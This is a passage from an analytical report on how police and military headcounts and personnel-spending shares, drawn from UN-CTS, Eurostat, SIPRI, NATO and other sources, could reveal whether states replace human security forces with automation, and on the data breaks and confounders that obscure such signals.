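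The table also gives a rough false-alarm rate. The audit has trends of nine years or more for 42 countries and territories, and in six of them the number of police relative to population fell by at least 3% a year. A screen set at that level would have flagged one place in seven, though none of the declines came from automation. If yearly changes followed a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a fall would have to exceed 5% a year to be rarer than about one case in forty. Over ten years, that means losing 40% of the force relative to population. Even this threshold would have flagged South Africa, which averaged −6.2% over seven years, and Kazakhstan, which averaged −5.3% over five. A state that automated gradually and cut its force by 1% a year would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

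Part of this spread probably comes from how police were counted, although Harrendorf and Smit deleted or replaced values that did not fit the rest of a country's series. Elsewhere in the survey, they found a figure for prosecutions in England and Wales that appeared to be ten times too high, and Ukraine had apparently entered its total for juveniles prosecuted in the box for girls. In Tajikistan, the number of judges per capita rose by 23.7% a year for eleven years. Harrendorf and Smit thought this might reflect a change in reporting but could not confirm it.

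A country's own history is a much better baseline than the international average, provided that the history exists and the counting rules have not changed. In 24 of the 42 places with long trends, the police rate changed by no more than 1% a year in either direction. Germany went from 303.5 officers per 100,000 people to 303.8 in eleven years, and Denmark from 196.8 to 197.8. In countries like these, a steady fall of 2% or 3% a year would be unusual and worth explaining.

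### The counts since 2006

The police series most readers are likely to come across is Our World in Data's *Police officers per 1,000 people*. It uses Hanson and Sigman's state capacity dataset, whose police figures come from UN-CTS and cover 1973 to 2015, with a different number of countries each year. As of August 2026 the series still ended in 2015, so it covers almost none of the period in which police forces have bought AI systems.

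EIGE's *Personnel in the criminal justice system by sex* has more recent European data, drawn from the joint Eurostat and UNODC collection and covering 2008 to 2024. According to Eurostat's *Police, court and prison personnel statistics* (2025), EU countries had 1,537,588 police officers in 2023. The total had been rising since 2015, though by only 0.2% from 2022 to 2023. Where a country had not reported, Eurostat used that country's last available figure, so the total may be a little less steady than it looks. Across the EU as a whole, there is no sign yet of forces shrinking as they digitize.

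Comparing published totals from different years can easily lead to the opposite conclusion. Delano, a Luxembourg news outlet, reported Eurostat's figure for 2016 as 1.62 million officers, some 80,000 more than in 2023, but the United Kingdom was still a member in 2016. The same report gave Hungary 90 officers per 100,000 people, whereas the 2010 audit gave it 310 in 2004. If both figures measured the same thing, Hungary would have lost 71% of its police in twelve years. A change in who was counted is a far better explanation, because a real loss of that size would imply a collapse in public order or remarkable technology, and Hungary had neither.

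Ireland has a sound national series, but it can't show whether automation is reducing the need for officers. The Law Society of Ireland reports 14,307 uniformed officers in 2019 and 14,191 in 2024, a fall of less than 1%. Because the population grew from 4.92 million to 5.38 million, the number of officers per 100,000 people fell by 9%, from 291 to 264. Over roughly the same years the police budget rose by €800 million, or 45%. By the identity in the previous section, the personnel share must have fallen unless personnel spending per officer rose by about 46%. Early automation could produce this pattern, but so could pay rises, new civilian staff and a recruitment shortage, and only a breakdown of the budget could distinguish these causes.

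### Police budgets

UN-CTS also collected figures on police spending, but Harrendorf and colleagues left them out of their analysis. Each government reported one total in local currency, and it was unclear which items the total included. Exchange rates made comparisons between countries even harder. Because the totals were not broken down, they cannot show what share went to personnel.

The best replacement comes from national accounts. European governments classify all public spending by purpose, under the Classification of the Functions of Government (COFOG), and by type of transaction, such as pay, purchases and investment. Some governments elsewhere use the same classification, often in less detail. Eurostat's *Government expenditure on public order and safety* (2025) reports that EU spending on public order and safety in 2023 was 1.7% of GDP, including 0.9% for police services. Pay accounted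 for 69% of all public order and safety spending, purchases of goods and services for about 21%, and investment for about 8%.

The 69% personnel share covers courts, prisons and fire services as well as police, so it leaves the share for police alone very uncertain. Total pay comes to about 1.17% of GDP (69% of 1.7%), and the services other than police cost about 0.8%. If those services spent everything on pay, police pay would be 0.37% of GDP, or 41% of police spending. If they spent much less on pay, the police share could be as high as 100%.

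More detailed series can close that gap. DBnomics' *General government expenditure by function (COFOG)*, a public copy of Eurostat's dataset, breaks spending down by 80 categories of purpose and 32 accounting items for 33 countries and groupings. The European Central Bank (ECB) lists a series for investment in police services alone. Where a country publishes both pay and total spending for police services, dividing pay by the total gives the personnel share of police spending.

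EU governments have had to report the finer categories since reference year 2001, so a country's data can cover more than two decades, starting well before AI policing. Each year's figures are due eleven months after the year ends, which is quick compared with UN-CTS.

These accounts are an imperfect measure of automation. Eurostat includes border and coast guards under police services, so a new border fence or patrol fleet can lower pay's share of police spending. Research has its own category outside police services, so software developed in a public laboratory is not counted alongside the officers it might replace. Pay includes employers' social contributions but not the pensions that retired officers draw. The purchases category is as ambiguous as operations and maintenance, and investment varies sharply from year to year here too. Comparable breakdowns are hard to find for most authoritarian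 states.

### Surveillance on someone else's budget

A police force can do some of its work with machines it neither owns nor pays for. A city may buy a camera network through its transport department and give the police a login. A telecoms company's licence may require it to install equipment that stores and searches call records for police use, and the company may pass the cost on to its customers.

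Suppose that in the invented country with 36,000 officers and a $2.4 billion police budget, cities now spend $300 million a year on cameras and telecoms companies spend $100 million on searchable records. The police then dismiss 3,600 officers whose work these systems do. The headcount rate falls from 300 to 270 per 100,000. Personnel spending falls from $1.8 billion to $1.62 billion and the police budget to $2.22 billion, so the published personnel share falls from 75% to 73%. The share would be 62% if it also counted the cities' and companies' spending. Someone who looked only at the police budget would see that the force had been cut but not that its work had been automated.

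National accounts include part of the missing money. They cover the whole of government, including municipalities, so they count the cameras. But if the city bought them to manage traffic, its accountants may record them under transport rather than public order. The telecoms spending is left out unless the state reimburses the phone company. Eurostat defines government as bodies that do not sell their output on a market and are funded mainly by compulsory payments, and a phone company sells its output.

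This makes the personnel share most misleading in countries that build surveillance into cities, phone networks and payment systems instead of buying it for the police.

### The figures UNODC would like governments to collect

UNODC's 2022 guidelines propose that police forces collect much of the missing data. They suggest recording whether each member of staff is an officer or a civilian and which division they work in, which would allow separate counts of street officers and desk staff. They also suggest recording allocations and spending by budget line, including staffing, and by source of funds, and keeping a register of IT equipment with the date each item came into operation. With these records, an analyst could check whether staff left a division after it got a new IT system.

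UNODC describes the framework as a "wish list" and expects most countries to begin with only part of it. Its five highest priorities are staffing, criminal offences, arrests and detention, use of force, and professional conduct. Money and equipment are not among them. UNODC also acknowledges that national accounting rules often determine the form of police budgets. The guidelines' model example is the Australian Federal Police, whose budget for reducing criminal and security threats was due to fall from A$852 million in 2022–23 to A$780 million in 2025–26. The example gives only yearly totals, not separate figures for people and equipment.

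## Military numbers and military budgets: the SIPRI data

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute and the best-known source on military budgets, publishes one spending total per country per year, so its data alone give neither troop numbers nor personnel spending. According to SIPRI's *Frequently asked questions*, its archives hold many breakdowns into categories such as personnel and equipment, but governments define both the total and its parts so differently that SIPRI has not been able to report the breakdowns consistently between countries or over time. For troop numbers, it refers readers to *The Military Balance*, a yearbook from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London.

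SIPRI's totals are still useful for calculating personnel's share of military spending in countries that publish no better total, and the institute's notes on its methods are a good guide to what governments leave out.

### How SIPRI arrives at a total

SIPRI aims to count all current and capital spending on armed forces, defence ministries, other agencies that work on defence, and military space activities. This includes pay for soldiers and civilian staff, pensions for retired soldiers, operations and maintenance, procurement, research, construction, and military aid, which counts as the donor's spending. SIPRI excludes veterans' benefits and civil defence. It also excludes military involvement in non-military activities such as policing, according to SIPRI (2026), a fact sheet on spending in 2025. So if a ruler sends soldiers to patrol a city during unrest and the government records the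 cost separately, SIPRI's total leaves that cost out.

SIPRI counts paramilitary forces only if it judges them trained and equipped for military operations. NATO (2026) has a narrower rule. It includes spending on interior troops, national police and coast guards only in proportion to the forces that have military training and equipment, can operate under direct military authority, and could realistically deploy abroad. If a gendarmerie had 50,000 members and could send 5,000 abroad, NATO would count roughly a tenth of its cost. A guard that exists to protect the ruler at home would not count at all, although few enforcers matter more to a ruler's survival. Both rules suit their purpose of measuring military effort, but a force can be missing from both the military and the police statistics.

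SIPRI takes its figures first from governments' own budgets, white papers and answers to its annual questionnaire, then from international bodies such as NATO and the International Monetary Fund, and last from specialist journals and newspapers. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* sets out the general rule that the institute treats national data as accurate until it has convincing information to the contrary. Its staff also look for pensions, paramilitaries and arms purchases in the budgets of other ministries and add them where they can. SIPRI concedes that its data cannot be more reliable than the sources.

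When two sources overlap but disagree, SIPRI uses one directly and applies only the yearly percentage changes from the other. For example, if a government's own accounts give spending of 120 in 1988, and an older source that excludes pensions gives 100 for 1988 and 90 for 1987, SIPRI would put 1987 at 108. This keeps the trend smooth, but it assumes that the items missing from the older source changed at the same rate as the rest. Older sources often leave out military pensions, so this assumption affects estimates of spending on people.

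Figures for the most recent years are the least reliable because they use adopted or revised budgets and an estimated inflation rate. Perlo-Freeman, in *About SIPRI military expenditure data*, notes that SIPRI revises the whole database every year, partly to replace budgeted figures with actual spending. An analyst therefore can't add a new year from the latest edition to a series saved from an earlier one.

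SIPRI adjusts for inflation using consumer prices. Sköns and Stålenheim explain in *Sources and methods for military expenditure data* that the resulting trend measures what the money could have bought in civilian goods. A price index for military goods would better measure how many soldiers and weapons a budget buys, but most countries don't have one. This problem affects any calculation of spending per soldier over time, but not the personnel share, which divides one sum by another from the same country and year.

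SIPRI puts consistency within each country ahead of a common definition across countries. Like Eurostat, it advises users to compare a country with its own past. Such comparisons are less useful where the government changes what it discloses.

### China, Russia and Iran

China is the largest military spender whose total SIPRI has to add up from separate components. SIPRI estimates that China spent $336 billion on its military in 2025. SIPRI's estimates for recent years are around 1.4 times the official defence budget. The difference is mainly spending on the People's Armed Police (a paramilitary internal security force), payments to soldiers who leave or retire, military research funded outside the defence budget, and part of the coast guard.

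Spending on the People's Armed Police is the most relevant of these, because China's leaders would rely on that force to put down large-scale unrest. China published figures for it up to 2019. For 2020, SIPRI assumed that the spending changed at the same rate as the public security budget. If the force had cut its staff that year while the regular police bought cameras, the estimate could have risen anyway. The coast guard estimate has a similar weakness. SIPRI counted half of the coast guard's spending in 2015, 5.6 billion yuan, as military and raised it by 16% a year, the rate at which the number of ships grew. The estimate therefore doesn't reflect changes in crew size. *Sources and methods* also says that SIPRI's estimates never rest on assumptions or extrapolations, which seems to conflict with both procedures. The same page says that outsiders can only make an educated guess about military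 research.

The items SIPRI adds to China's official budget make the personnel share very uncertain. Chinese defence white papers from around 2010 put equipment at about a third of the official budget. If personnel took a similar share, it would account for about 33 of every 100 yuan in that budget, to which SIPRI would add about 40 yuan. If all 40 went on research and ships, personnel would take 33 of 140 yuan, or 24%. If all 40 went on armed police and retirement payments, personnel would take 73 of 140, or 52%. The true share lies somewhere in between, and it could change a lot within that range without any change in the official budget.

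SIPRI estimates that the classified share of Russia's national defence budget grew from 73% in 2024 to around 79% in 2025. The government also added a line for "classified social policy", which SIPRI connects with the mounting social cost of the war in Ukraine. *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026), from the European Defence Agency, the EU body that collects member states' defence figures, adds that recruitment incentives and money from regions and other ministries make Russian defence spending hard to assess. Much of this hidden spending goes to soldiers and their families.

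Iran's off-budget military spending goes more to machines. SIPRI puts the country's military spending at $7.4 billion in 2025, but the official budget leaves out funds, often from oil, that help fund parts of the drone and missile programmes.

These two kinds of secrecy distort the personnel share in opposite directions. A hypothetical state might publish a military budget of $8 billion, with $5 billion for personnel, a share of 63%. If it also spends $4 billion of oil money on drones, the real share is 5/12, or 42%. If its provinces instead pay $4 billion in bonuses to recruits, the real share is 9/12, or 75%. The published budget is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the ruler is buying machines or paying ever more to keep people in the ranks.

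The share of military spending that goes to personnel depends on which funds an analyst counts, even when none of them are secret. SIPRI reports that Türkiye's special fund for its arms industry made up 22% of the country's military spending in 2025. By NATO's figures, Türkiye's personnel share was about 41%. Leaving the fund out of the total would raise that share to roughly 52%, with no change in spending on personnel.

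### The states without a figure

SIPRI makes no estimate for a country that releases no official data. Its world and regional totals exclude nine states because they have reported nothing for years:

| State | Last year with data |
|---|---|
| Turkmenistan | 1999 |
| Eritrea | 2003 |
| Uzbekistan | 2003 |
| Djibouti | 2008 |
| Laos | 2013 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2014 |
| Yemen | 2014 |
| North Korea | 2018 |
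| Sudan | 2021 |

SIPRI also leaves out Cuba, Syria and Venezuela because it lacks the economic data to convert their spending into constant dollars. Venezuela has not published its military spending for several years in any case.

Poverty and war explain only some of the states missing from the database. The others include several of the world's most closed governments and the United Arab Emirates, which is rich enough to keep accounts. A ruler could hide a move from soldiers to machines without falsifying anything, because a government that stops publishing figures drops out of the database. But few states are missing, and China, Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Algeria all have totals. For most authoritarian states, the problem is the lack of a breakdown between spending on people and spending on equipment.

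### NATO's split between people and equipment

SIPRI's own examples of equipment shares are old. They put Germany at 16–17%, India at a little over 25% in 2011, and Burkina Faso between 1.4% and 6.8% from 2007 to 2010. The institute's general remark that spending on arms makes up no more than a third of military spending has also aged. NATO's estimates for 2025 put equipment above a third in eleven of the 31 members that have armed forces. (Iceland has none.)

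NATO publishes the best regular breakdown of defence spending. Each member's defence ministry reports its spending under an agreed definition, and the results may differ considerably from national budgets (NATO, 2025). The categories differ a little from the usual division of a defence budget. Equipment includes research devoted to major equipment, infrastructure has its own category, and "other" covers operations and maintenance, the remaining research, and anything not allocated elsewhere.

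NATO printed the figures for 2014 to 2025 in the annual report it released in March 2026. Those for 2025 are estimates. Dividing each member's GDP by its GDP per head gives the population, and from that the headcount rate:

| Member | Service members, thousands, 2014 and 2025 | Per 100,000 people, 2014 and 2025 | Personnel share, 2014 and 2025 | Equipment share, 2014 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
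| Poland | 99 → 253 | 260 → 680 | 51% → 30% | 19% → 51% |
| United Kingdom | 169 → 126 | 260 → 180 | 37% → 29% | 23% → 36% |
| Greece | 107 → 104 | 980 → 990 | 77% → 58% | 8% → 26% |
| Türkiye | 427 → 370 | 550 → 430 | 57% → 41% | 25% → 27% |
| United States | 1,338 → 1,291 | 420 → 380 | 35% → 27% | 26% → 30% |

In 2014 Poland and Britain had the same number of service members per capita. By 2025 Poland's published headcount had grown two and a half times and Britain's had shrunk by a quarter, but the share of military spending that went to personnel was within a quarter of a percentage point in the two countries. In 2021 prices, Polish personnel spending roughly doubled, from about $5 billion to almost $10 billion, but equipment spending grew much faster. British personnel spending stayed at about $23 billion. Someone looking only at the personnel share would conclude that the two forces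 had changed in the same way.

The same pattern holds across the alliance. Between 2014 and 2025 the personnel share fell in all 31 countries, while the number of service members rose in 16 and fell in 15. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), from a Washington research centre, calculates that the average personnel share dropped from almost 60% to 35%, while the equipment share rose from 13% to nearly 32%. Across Canada and the European countries that were NATO members throughout, the total number of service members rose by about 4%, but excluding Poland it fell by 4%. Rearmament explains most of the change in the shares, and a falling personnel share was almost no indication of whether a force was shrinking.

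The newest edition of the tables continues the trend. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026), which accompanied the July 2026 release, reports that European members and Canada raised core defence spending by nearly 20% in 2025. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), an Estonian research centre's summary of the new figures, reports that every member except Norway expects to spend at least 20% of its defence budget on equipment in 2026, and that Albania, Luxembourg and Poland expect to reach 50%.

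### Breaks and bursts in the NATO series

Some of the largest changes in the tables seem to come from how spending is classified, not from changes in people or machines. In the United States, the personnel share fell from 38.5% in 2020 to 28.3% in 2021, while the number of service members stayed at about 1.35 million. The shares for equipment and infrastructure barely changed, and the ten points reappeared under "other". A change in classification explains this much better than a real cut, which would have reduced personnel spending by about a quarter in one year with no fall in headcount. The share had also jumped from 36.6% in 2015 to 45.0% in 2016. These two breaks nearly cancel out, leaving a net fall of less than two points. Most of the eight-point fall between 2014 and 2025 comes from the gradual decline between them, from 45.0% in 2016 to 38.5% in 2020. Since 2021, the share has fallen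 by only one point.

Headcounts also have breaks. The number of service members in Poland rose by 44%, from 116,200 in 2020 to 166,800 in 2021, but personnel spending grew by only about 4% in real terms. If both figures were right, the average cost per service member fell by 28% in one year. Poland may well have begun to count people it had left out before, such as part-time territorial soldiers. Even so, its headcount grew by about 50% between 2021 and 2025. Britain's headcount fell by 16% between 2014 and 2015, while personnel spending fell by only 2%, so the actual reduction in headcount since 2014 is probably smaller than a quarter.

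Comparing growth in headcount with growth in personnel spending is an easy way to find such breaks, but it can't always distinguish them from real changes in headcount. Türkiye's count dropped from 455,900 in 2022 to 365,300 in 2023 while its personnel spending rose. Türkiye could have changed its counting, but it could also have released tens of thousands of conscripts, who cost very little, without much effect on its budget.

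The tables also show some extreme cases of equipment bought in bursts. Bulgaria's defence budget rose from 1.6 billion leva in 2018 to 3.8 billion in 2019, then fell to 1.9 billion in 2020. The share spent on personnel went from 63% to 29% and then to 64%, while the number of service members stayed between 24,400 and 25,000. In Greece the share fell from 75% in 2020 to 46% in 2022, then rose to 62% a year later. Greek spending on personnel hardly changed while the share was falling, and the number of service members varied by about 2%. Averaging over several years would reduce both swings, but even a three-year average would have shown a sharp and misleading decline for Greece.

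Estimates for the latest year can mislead too, because governments tend to fall short of ambitious equipment plans more often than they underspend on pay. In June 2025, NATO expected Slovenia to spend 2.02% of its GDP on defence that year. Actual spending was 1.57%, a correction Slovenia made after a change of government in June 2026. The March 2026 tables, which predate the correction, show Slovenia's personnel share falling from 52% in 2024 to 36% in 2025. If Slovenia paid its staff as planned and the entire shortfall came from other spending, the 2025 share was about 47%, and two thirds of the apparent fall never happened. Albania and Czechia also expected to reach 2% in 2025 and did not.

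Pensions delay the fall in personnel spending for much longer. Suppose a force spends $10 billion, with $3.5 billion on pay and $1.5 billion on pensions, and it replaces half its staff with machines that cost as much as those people did. Pay falls to $1.75 billion, but the pension bill stays the same for years, so personnel spending falls by only 35% although the headcount has halved. Spending falls by less if the dismissed soldiers retire early. Pay alone would give analysts a clearer signal, but NATO does not publish pay and pensions separately.

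### Why the sources disagree, and why they agree

European Defence Agency figures, which cover a similar group of countries over a shorter period, show the same pattern. Personnel's share of EU members' defence spending fell from 39.6% in 2023 to 31.4% in 2025. Over those two years the number of personnel grew by 3.8%, while spending on procurement and research grew by 75% in real terms.

The identity from the section on substitution can separate the causes of the fall in the personnel share. The agency's figures imply that total spending rose by about 40% and personnel spending by about 11%, so spending per person rose by about 7%. Growing staff and rising pay both pushed the personnel share up, but it fell because the rest of the budget grew several times as fast as personnel spending.

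The agency acknowledges that some large spenders supplied incomplete figures for 2025 and that countries account for operations and maintenance in different ways. The "other/undeclared" category shrank from 16.8% of spending in 2023 to 10.8% in 2025, while operations and maintenance rose from 15.5% to 23.4%. Some of that rise may be money that governments had previously left undeclared.

SIPRI's 2026 fact sheet reports substantial differences between its totals and NATO's for 2025. NATO's figure for Canada was $5.0 billion higher than SIPRI's $37.5 billion, and NATO did not disclose what the additional spending covered. SIPRI says NATO's totals are getting harder to check because NATO publishes no disaggregated data or technical details about its calculations. The choice of total affects the personnel share. NATO puts Canada's at 38.7%, but dividing the same personnel spending by SIPRI's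 smaller total gives about 44%. An analyst who took personnel spending from one source and the total from the other could mistake this gap of about five percentage points for a real change.

In 2025 NATO members agreed to spend 5% of GDP on defence by 2035, including up to 1.5% of GDP on loosely defined "defence- and security-related" items. SIPRI warns that the target may tempt governments to relabel civilian projects as military, and mentions Italy's reported attempt to include a bridge to Sicily. NATO reports core spending separately, but if such projects were counted in the core figures, the share spent on personnel would fall without any change in the armed forces.

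SIPRI also counts military aid as part of the donor's spending, while NATO's definition excludes direct military aid to partner countries. SIPRI attributes most of the 7.5% fall in American military spending in 2025 to the end of new aid packages for Ukraine. Such aid raises the donor's total and lowers the share spent on personnel without changing how many soldiers the donor needs.

Agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because they borrow data from each other. SIPRI uses NATO and IMF data where it lacks national documents, and it takes the number of Chinese coast guard ships from *The Military Balance*. The European Defence Agency fills gaps for 2026 with figures from IISS and Janes, a defence intelligence company. All of them ultimately depend on what defence ministries choose to report.

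### The UN report

Outside NATO and the EU, the main international source that separates personnel from other military spending is the United Nations Report on Military Expenditures. The UN asks every member state for its military spending once a year. The standard form separates personnel, operations and maintenance, procurement, construction, and research, and has a line for conscripts. In principle, this is enough to compute the personnel share for any country.

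Reporting is voluntary, and most governments don't take part in a given year. About 80 did so at the peak in the early 2000s, and far fewer have in recent years. Governments can submit a simplified form with much less detail. SIPRI uses the returns as one source among several, but notes that they are self-reported and often differ considerably from its own figures.

A government that reports every year, on the full form and with constant definitions, gives outsiders a usable series. But reporting is voluntary. A country that shifts its spending from soldiers to autonomous weapons might have military reasons to stop disclosing the details, so the series would be most likely to end when it could reveal that shift.

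### Counting soldiers

The main sources for military headcounts count different people. *The Military Balance* lists active forces, reserves and paramilitaries separately for each country. The World Bank takes its series on armed forces personnel from that yearbook, but adds paramilitaries to active forces where their training, organization, equipment and control suggest that they could support or replace the regular military. NATO counts the peacetime strength of its members' armed forces and leaves out trained reserves, even those at high readiness.

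Correlates of War, an academic project with data going back to 1816, counts only troops that the national government commands and intends to use against foreign adversaries. That suits research on wars between states, but it excludes forces whose only job is to control the population.

China shows how much the definition of armed forces matters. In recent years, *The Military Balance* has listed about 2 million active service members there and about half a million people in the People's Armed Police. The World Bank counts both, so its total is around 2.5 million, a quarter higher. If China moved 200,000 soldiers into the People's Armed Police, its active forces would shrink by a tenth, but the World Bank's total would not change. The World Bank's broader definition is better for studying enforcers, although it still excludes ordinary police.

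Other groups distort all these series:

- *Conscripts* count the same as professionals, however short their service. An army that drafts 100,000 people a year for twelve months has 100,000 conscripts at any time. If it cuts the term to six months, it has 50,000, though it trains as many people as before.
- *Reservists* don't appear in active counts until the government calls them up, at which point a force can grow enormously within weeks, as Ukraine's did in 2022.
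- *Contractors* appear in none of the series, even when they guard bases or maintain the drones that replaced soldiers.

Troop figures for closed states are estimates, and they may stay the same for years because outsiders have learned nothing new. *The Military Balance* has listed about 1.28 million active service members for North Korea in one edition after another, while SIPRI's database has had no North Korean spending figures since 2018. The constant troop figure is not evidence that the army has stayed the same size, and a substantial cut could go unnoticed for a long time.

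For many countries, the only ratio available is total military spending divided by the number of service members. SIPRI publishes spending and IISS publishes headcounts, so the ratio can be calculated for most of the world, including many authoritarian states that do not publish a breakdown of their spending. The European Defence Agency calculates it for the EU, where spending per service member rose from €253,000 in 2024 to €297,000 in 2025. Replacing people with equipment would raise this ratio, but so would pay rises and rearmament, and the EU's increase came while its forces were growing.

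## Other reasons security forces shrink or spend more on equipment

Many armies and some police forces were shrinking, or moving money from people to equipment, long before any of them used AI. A government may end conscription, rearm, run short of recruits, cut its budget or hire contractors, and each of these can change the headcount rate, the personnel share or both. An analyst needs to know which of these causes was at work before reading either number as a sign of substitution, and usually needs at least one more fact to tell.

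### Professionalization

Professionalization has probably reduced military headcounts in Europe more than anything else since the Cold War, and France is a well-documented example. President Jacques Chirac announced the end of national service on 22 February 1996, as Boisserie (2016) recalls in a study of the reform. The programme law that followed set the number of defence posts for each year in advance, down to 440,206 in 2002, according to the text published by the French Sénat. Marini and Trucy (2001), in *Rapport général*, a report for the Senate's finance committee, compared the ministry's posts before and after the reform:

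| Posts | 1996 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 38,456 | 37,738 |
| Non-commissioned officers | 214,828 | 200,516 |
| Professional soldiers in the ranks | 44,552 | 92,184 |
| Young volunteers on short contracts | 0 | 24,788 |
| Civilians | 73,747 | 80,995 |
| Conscripts | 201,498 | 0 |
| Total | 573,081 | 436,221 |

The total fell by 24% in six years. Uniformed posts fell more, by 29%, because the ministry also moved some administrative and technical work from soldiers to civilians. An analyst who looked only at the military headcount would see one of the steepest declines in any large democracy.

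The pay bill, meanwhile, rose by 15.2%. Together the two changes imply that pay per post went up by about half, before adjusting for inflation. Almost all of that increase came from removing conscripts, who cost very little. Excluding conscripts, the number of posts grew by 17%, from 371,583 to 436,221, slightly more than the pay bill. Pay did rise a lot in the lowest ranks, where the ministry had to attract volunteers. The lowest-ranking professional soldier earned 4,100 francs a month at the start of the programme and 6,727 by late 2001.

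Marini and Trucy attribute only a quarter of the increase in the pay bill to professionalization. Pay agreements across the civil service accounted for 45%, and another 26% came from changes in what the defence budget covered, such as the absorption of the ministry for veterans. Professionalization also saved about €800 million on running costs other than pay. Spending on food fell by 39% between 1997 and 2002.

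As the food bill suggests, conscription can make the personnel share misleading. A state pays conscripts mostly in kind, with meals and a bunk, and they bear much of the cost of their service in lost earnings. French accounts record the meals outside pay. When volunteers replace conscripts, the state takes on more of that cost through its payroll, so personnel spending can rise even as the force uses less labour.

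As a result, the force shrank while pay rose from 76% of the ministry's running budget in 1997 to about 80% in 2002. That budget excludes equipment, but pay's share of the whole defence budget probably rose too, because the ministry kept covering its overruns with money meant for equipment. Marini and Trucy calculate that overseas operations alone took as much of that money as a second nuclear aircraft carrier would have cost.

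Automation can also reduce headcount while raising the personnel share, if machines are poor substitutes for people and the ruler wants no more than the original result. These two figures therefore can't distinguish France in the 1990s from a force that is automating, but the equipment budget can. A force that replaces people with machines has to acquire the machines, and France was taking money out of procurement. French units also trained less than the programme law required, so the smaller force may not have been producing the same result. The pattern of cuts also helps distinguish the two cases, since nearly all the posts that disappeared were conscripts', whatever work they did.

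China's military reform of the 2010s is harder to classify. China Daily's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), a reprint of a government white paper, puts the official defence budget at 669 billion yuan in 2012 and 1,043 billion in 2017. Over roughly the same period, the military cut 300,000 troops, or 13%, leaving 2 million. Aviation Week's *China Shifts Defense Spending Toward Equipment*, citing the same white paper, reports that equipment's share of spending rose from 33.2% in 2010 to 41.1% in 2017. Equipment spending had previously been about equal to each of the other two categories.

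Some of China's cuts were to jobs that weapons could not replace, even though its smaller headcount, bigger budget and larger equipment share are what we would expect if equipment easily replaced people. According to the white paper, as reported by China Daily, the military abolished nearly half of its noncombatant jobs and about a quarter of office posts in units above regiment level, and closed or simplified organizations for artistic performance, sport and news. Some of the office cuts may well reflect better information systems, and China was buying ships and aircraft that need fewer people for the firepower they carry. The white paper's equipment category is also broad, covering repairs, transport and storage as well as purchases and research.

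France and China both professionalized their forces, and headcounts fell in each country. Personnel's share of spending moved in opposite directions because the Chinese budget was growing by more than 9% a year while the French budget was nearly flat. Professionalization reliably lowers the headcount rate, but its effect on the personnel share depends on the rest of the budget.

### Rearmament

Rearmament lowers the share of defence spending that goes to personnel, and it usually leaves headcount steady or raises it. Germany is the clearest case in NATO's tables. Between 2014 and 2025, its personnel share fell from 51% to 25%, while its number of service members rose from 178,800 to 182,300. In 2021 prices, its defence spending rose from about $47 billion to about $105 billion. Personnel spending grew by about 12%, from roughly $24 billion to $26 billion, while equipment spending grew fivefold,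 from $6 billion to $31 billion.

Most of the rise in defence spending by NATO's European members and Canada came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CSIS calculates that their spending grew 33% in real terms between 2014 and 2022, and another 54% in the next three years.

Policy also directly affects the share of defence budgets spent on personnel. At their 2014 summit in Wales, NATO members agreed to aim to spend 20% of their defence budgets on equipment. Seven of the 27 members with armed forces met that target that year. In 2025, all of the 31 except Belgium, Albania and Estonia did, the German broadcaster DW reported in March 2026. A government that raises its equipment share to meet the target must lower the share of something else, usually personnel. The personnel share therefore partly reflects compliance with NATO guidelines, whatever technology the equipment contains.

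Absolute personnel spending distinguishes rearmament from substitution better than personnel's share of spending does. Under rearmament it stays level or grows, as in Germany, whereas under substitution it should eventually fall, or at least fall below what the same force would have cost without it. But rearmament might turn into substitution. ICDS lists drones and air defence alongside tanks and ships among members' recent purchasing priorities, and some of this equipment will arrive years after the money is committed. If Germany's planned number of soldiers falls once its new equipment is in service, the spending of the 2020s will look like the start of automation. Governments' published troop targets are therefore worth recording every year.

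### Pay and pensions

Higher pay raises the personnel share of spending and leaves headcount unchanged, unless a fixed budget forces cuts elsewhere. In France, the cuts fell on training and maintenance. By 2002, civil-service pay agreements were adding €815 million a year to the defence pay bill, with no change in what soldiers did. Between 1997 and 2002, pay and social charges rose by 11.5%, while the rest of the running budget fell by 13.1%. A 1999 Sénat report noted that non-pay funding was falling faster than the number of people, by 5.2% in 1998 and 5.9% in 1999.

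Pensions have the same effect after a longer delay, and cutting a force tends to increase pension spending. The French ministry let some officers retire early on the pension of the next rank up. It also paid departing career soldiers tax-free lump sums of up to 45 months' basic pay, which cost about €627 million over the programme. So while headcount was falling, part of the personnel budget went to paying people to leave.

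To interpret a rising personnel share of spending, analysts also need to compare pay per person with pay in similar civilian jobs. If headcount and equipment stay level and soldiers' pay rises in line with everyone else's, wage growth explains the larger share without any change in the use of machines. A pay rise well above the civilian trend is usually a sign of a shortage of recruits.

### Recruitment shortages and ageing populations

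A shortage of recruits can shrink a force against the government's wishes. By NATO's count, active American forces fell 5%, from 1,349,000 in 2021 to 1,280,700 in 2024. Heritage Foundation's *2023 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2022) attributes undermanned Army formations, critical shortages in some specialities and lower readiness to a recruiting crisis. Heritage is a conservative think tank that wants a larger army, so it has a reason to stress the damage, but its description fits a force that lost people and did not find another way to do their work.

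Comparing authorized posts with filled ones helps distinguish automation from recruitment problems, because a government abolishes posts it has automated but keeps advertising those it can't fill. In August 2001 the French ministry had filled only 78% of its 18,250 posts for young volunteers, and its gendarmerie only about two thirds of its own. France seems to be in a similar position again. Its programme law for 2024–2030 provides for more personnel, and a report by the Assemblée nationale treats recruitment and retention as central to the law, but NATO's count of French service members fell from 207,100 in 2022 to 201,700 in 2025.

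The number of authorized posts and the number of people employed can change by very different amounts. Between 1997 and 1998, the French ministry's authorized total fell by 26,000, while the average number of people it actually employed fell by 60,000. An analyst who switched between the two series, or who had only one, could badly misjudge how fast staffing was declining.

The effect of a recruit shortage on the personnel share depends on how the government responds. Leaving posts vacant saves on pay, which lowers the share. Bonuses and pay rises increase it, and they may not fill the posts. Marini and Trucy note that the United States and Britain had been raising their spending on pay and running costs by 2% a year in real terms and still missed their targets for recruits in the ranks.

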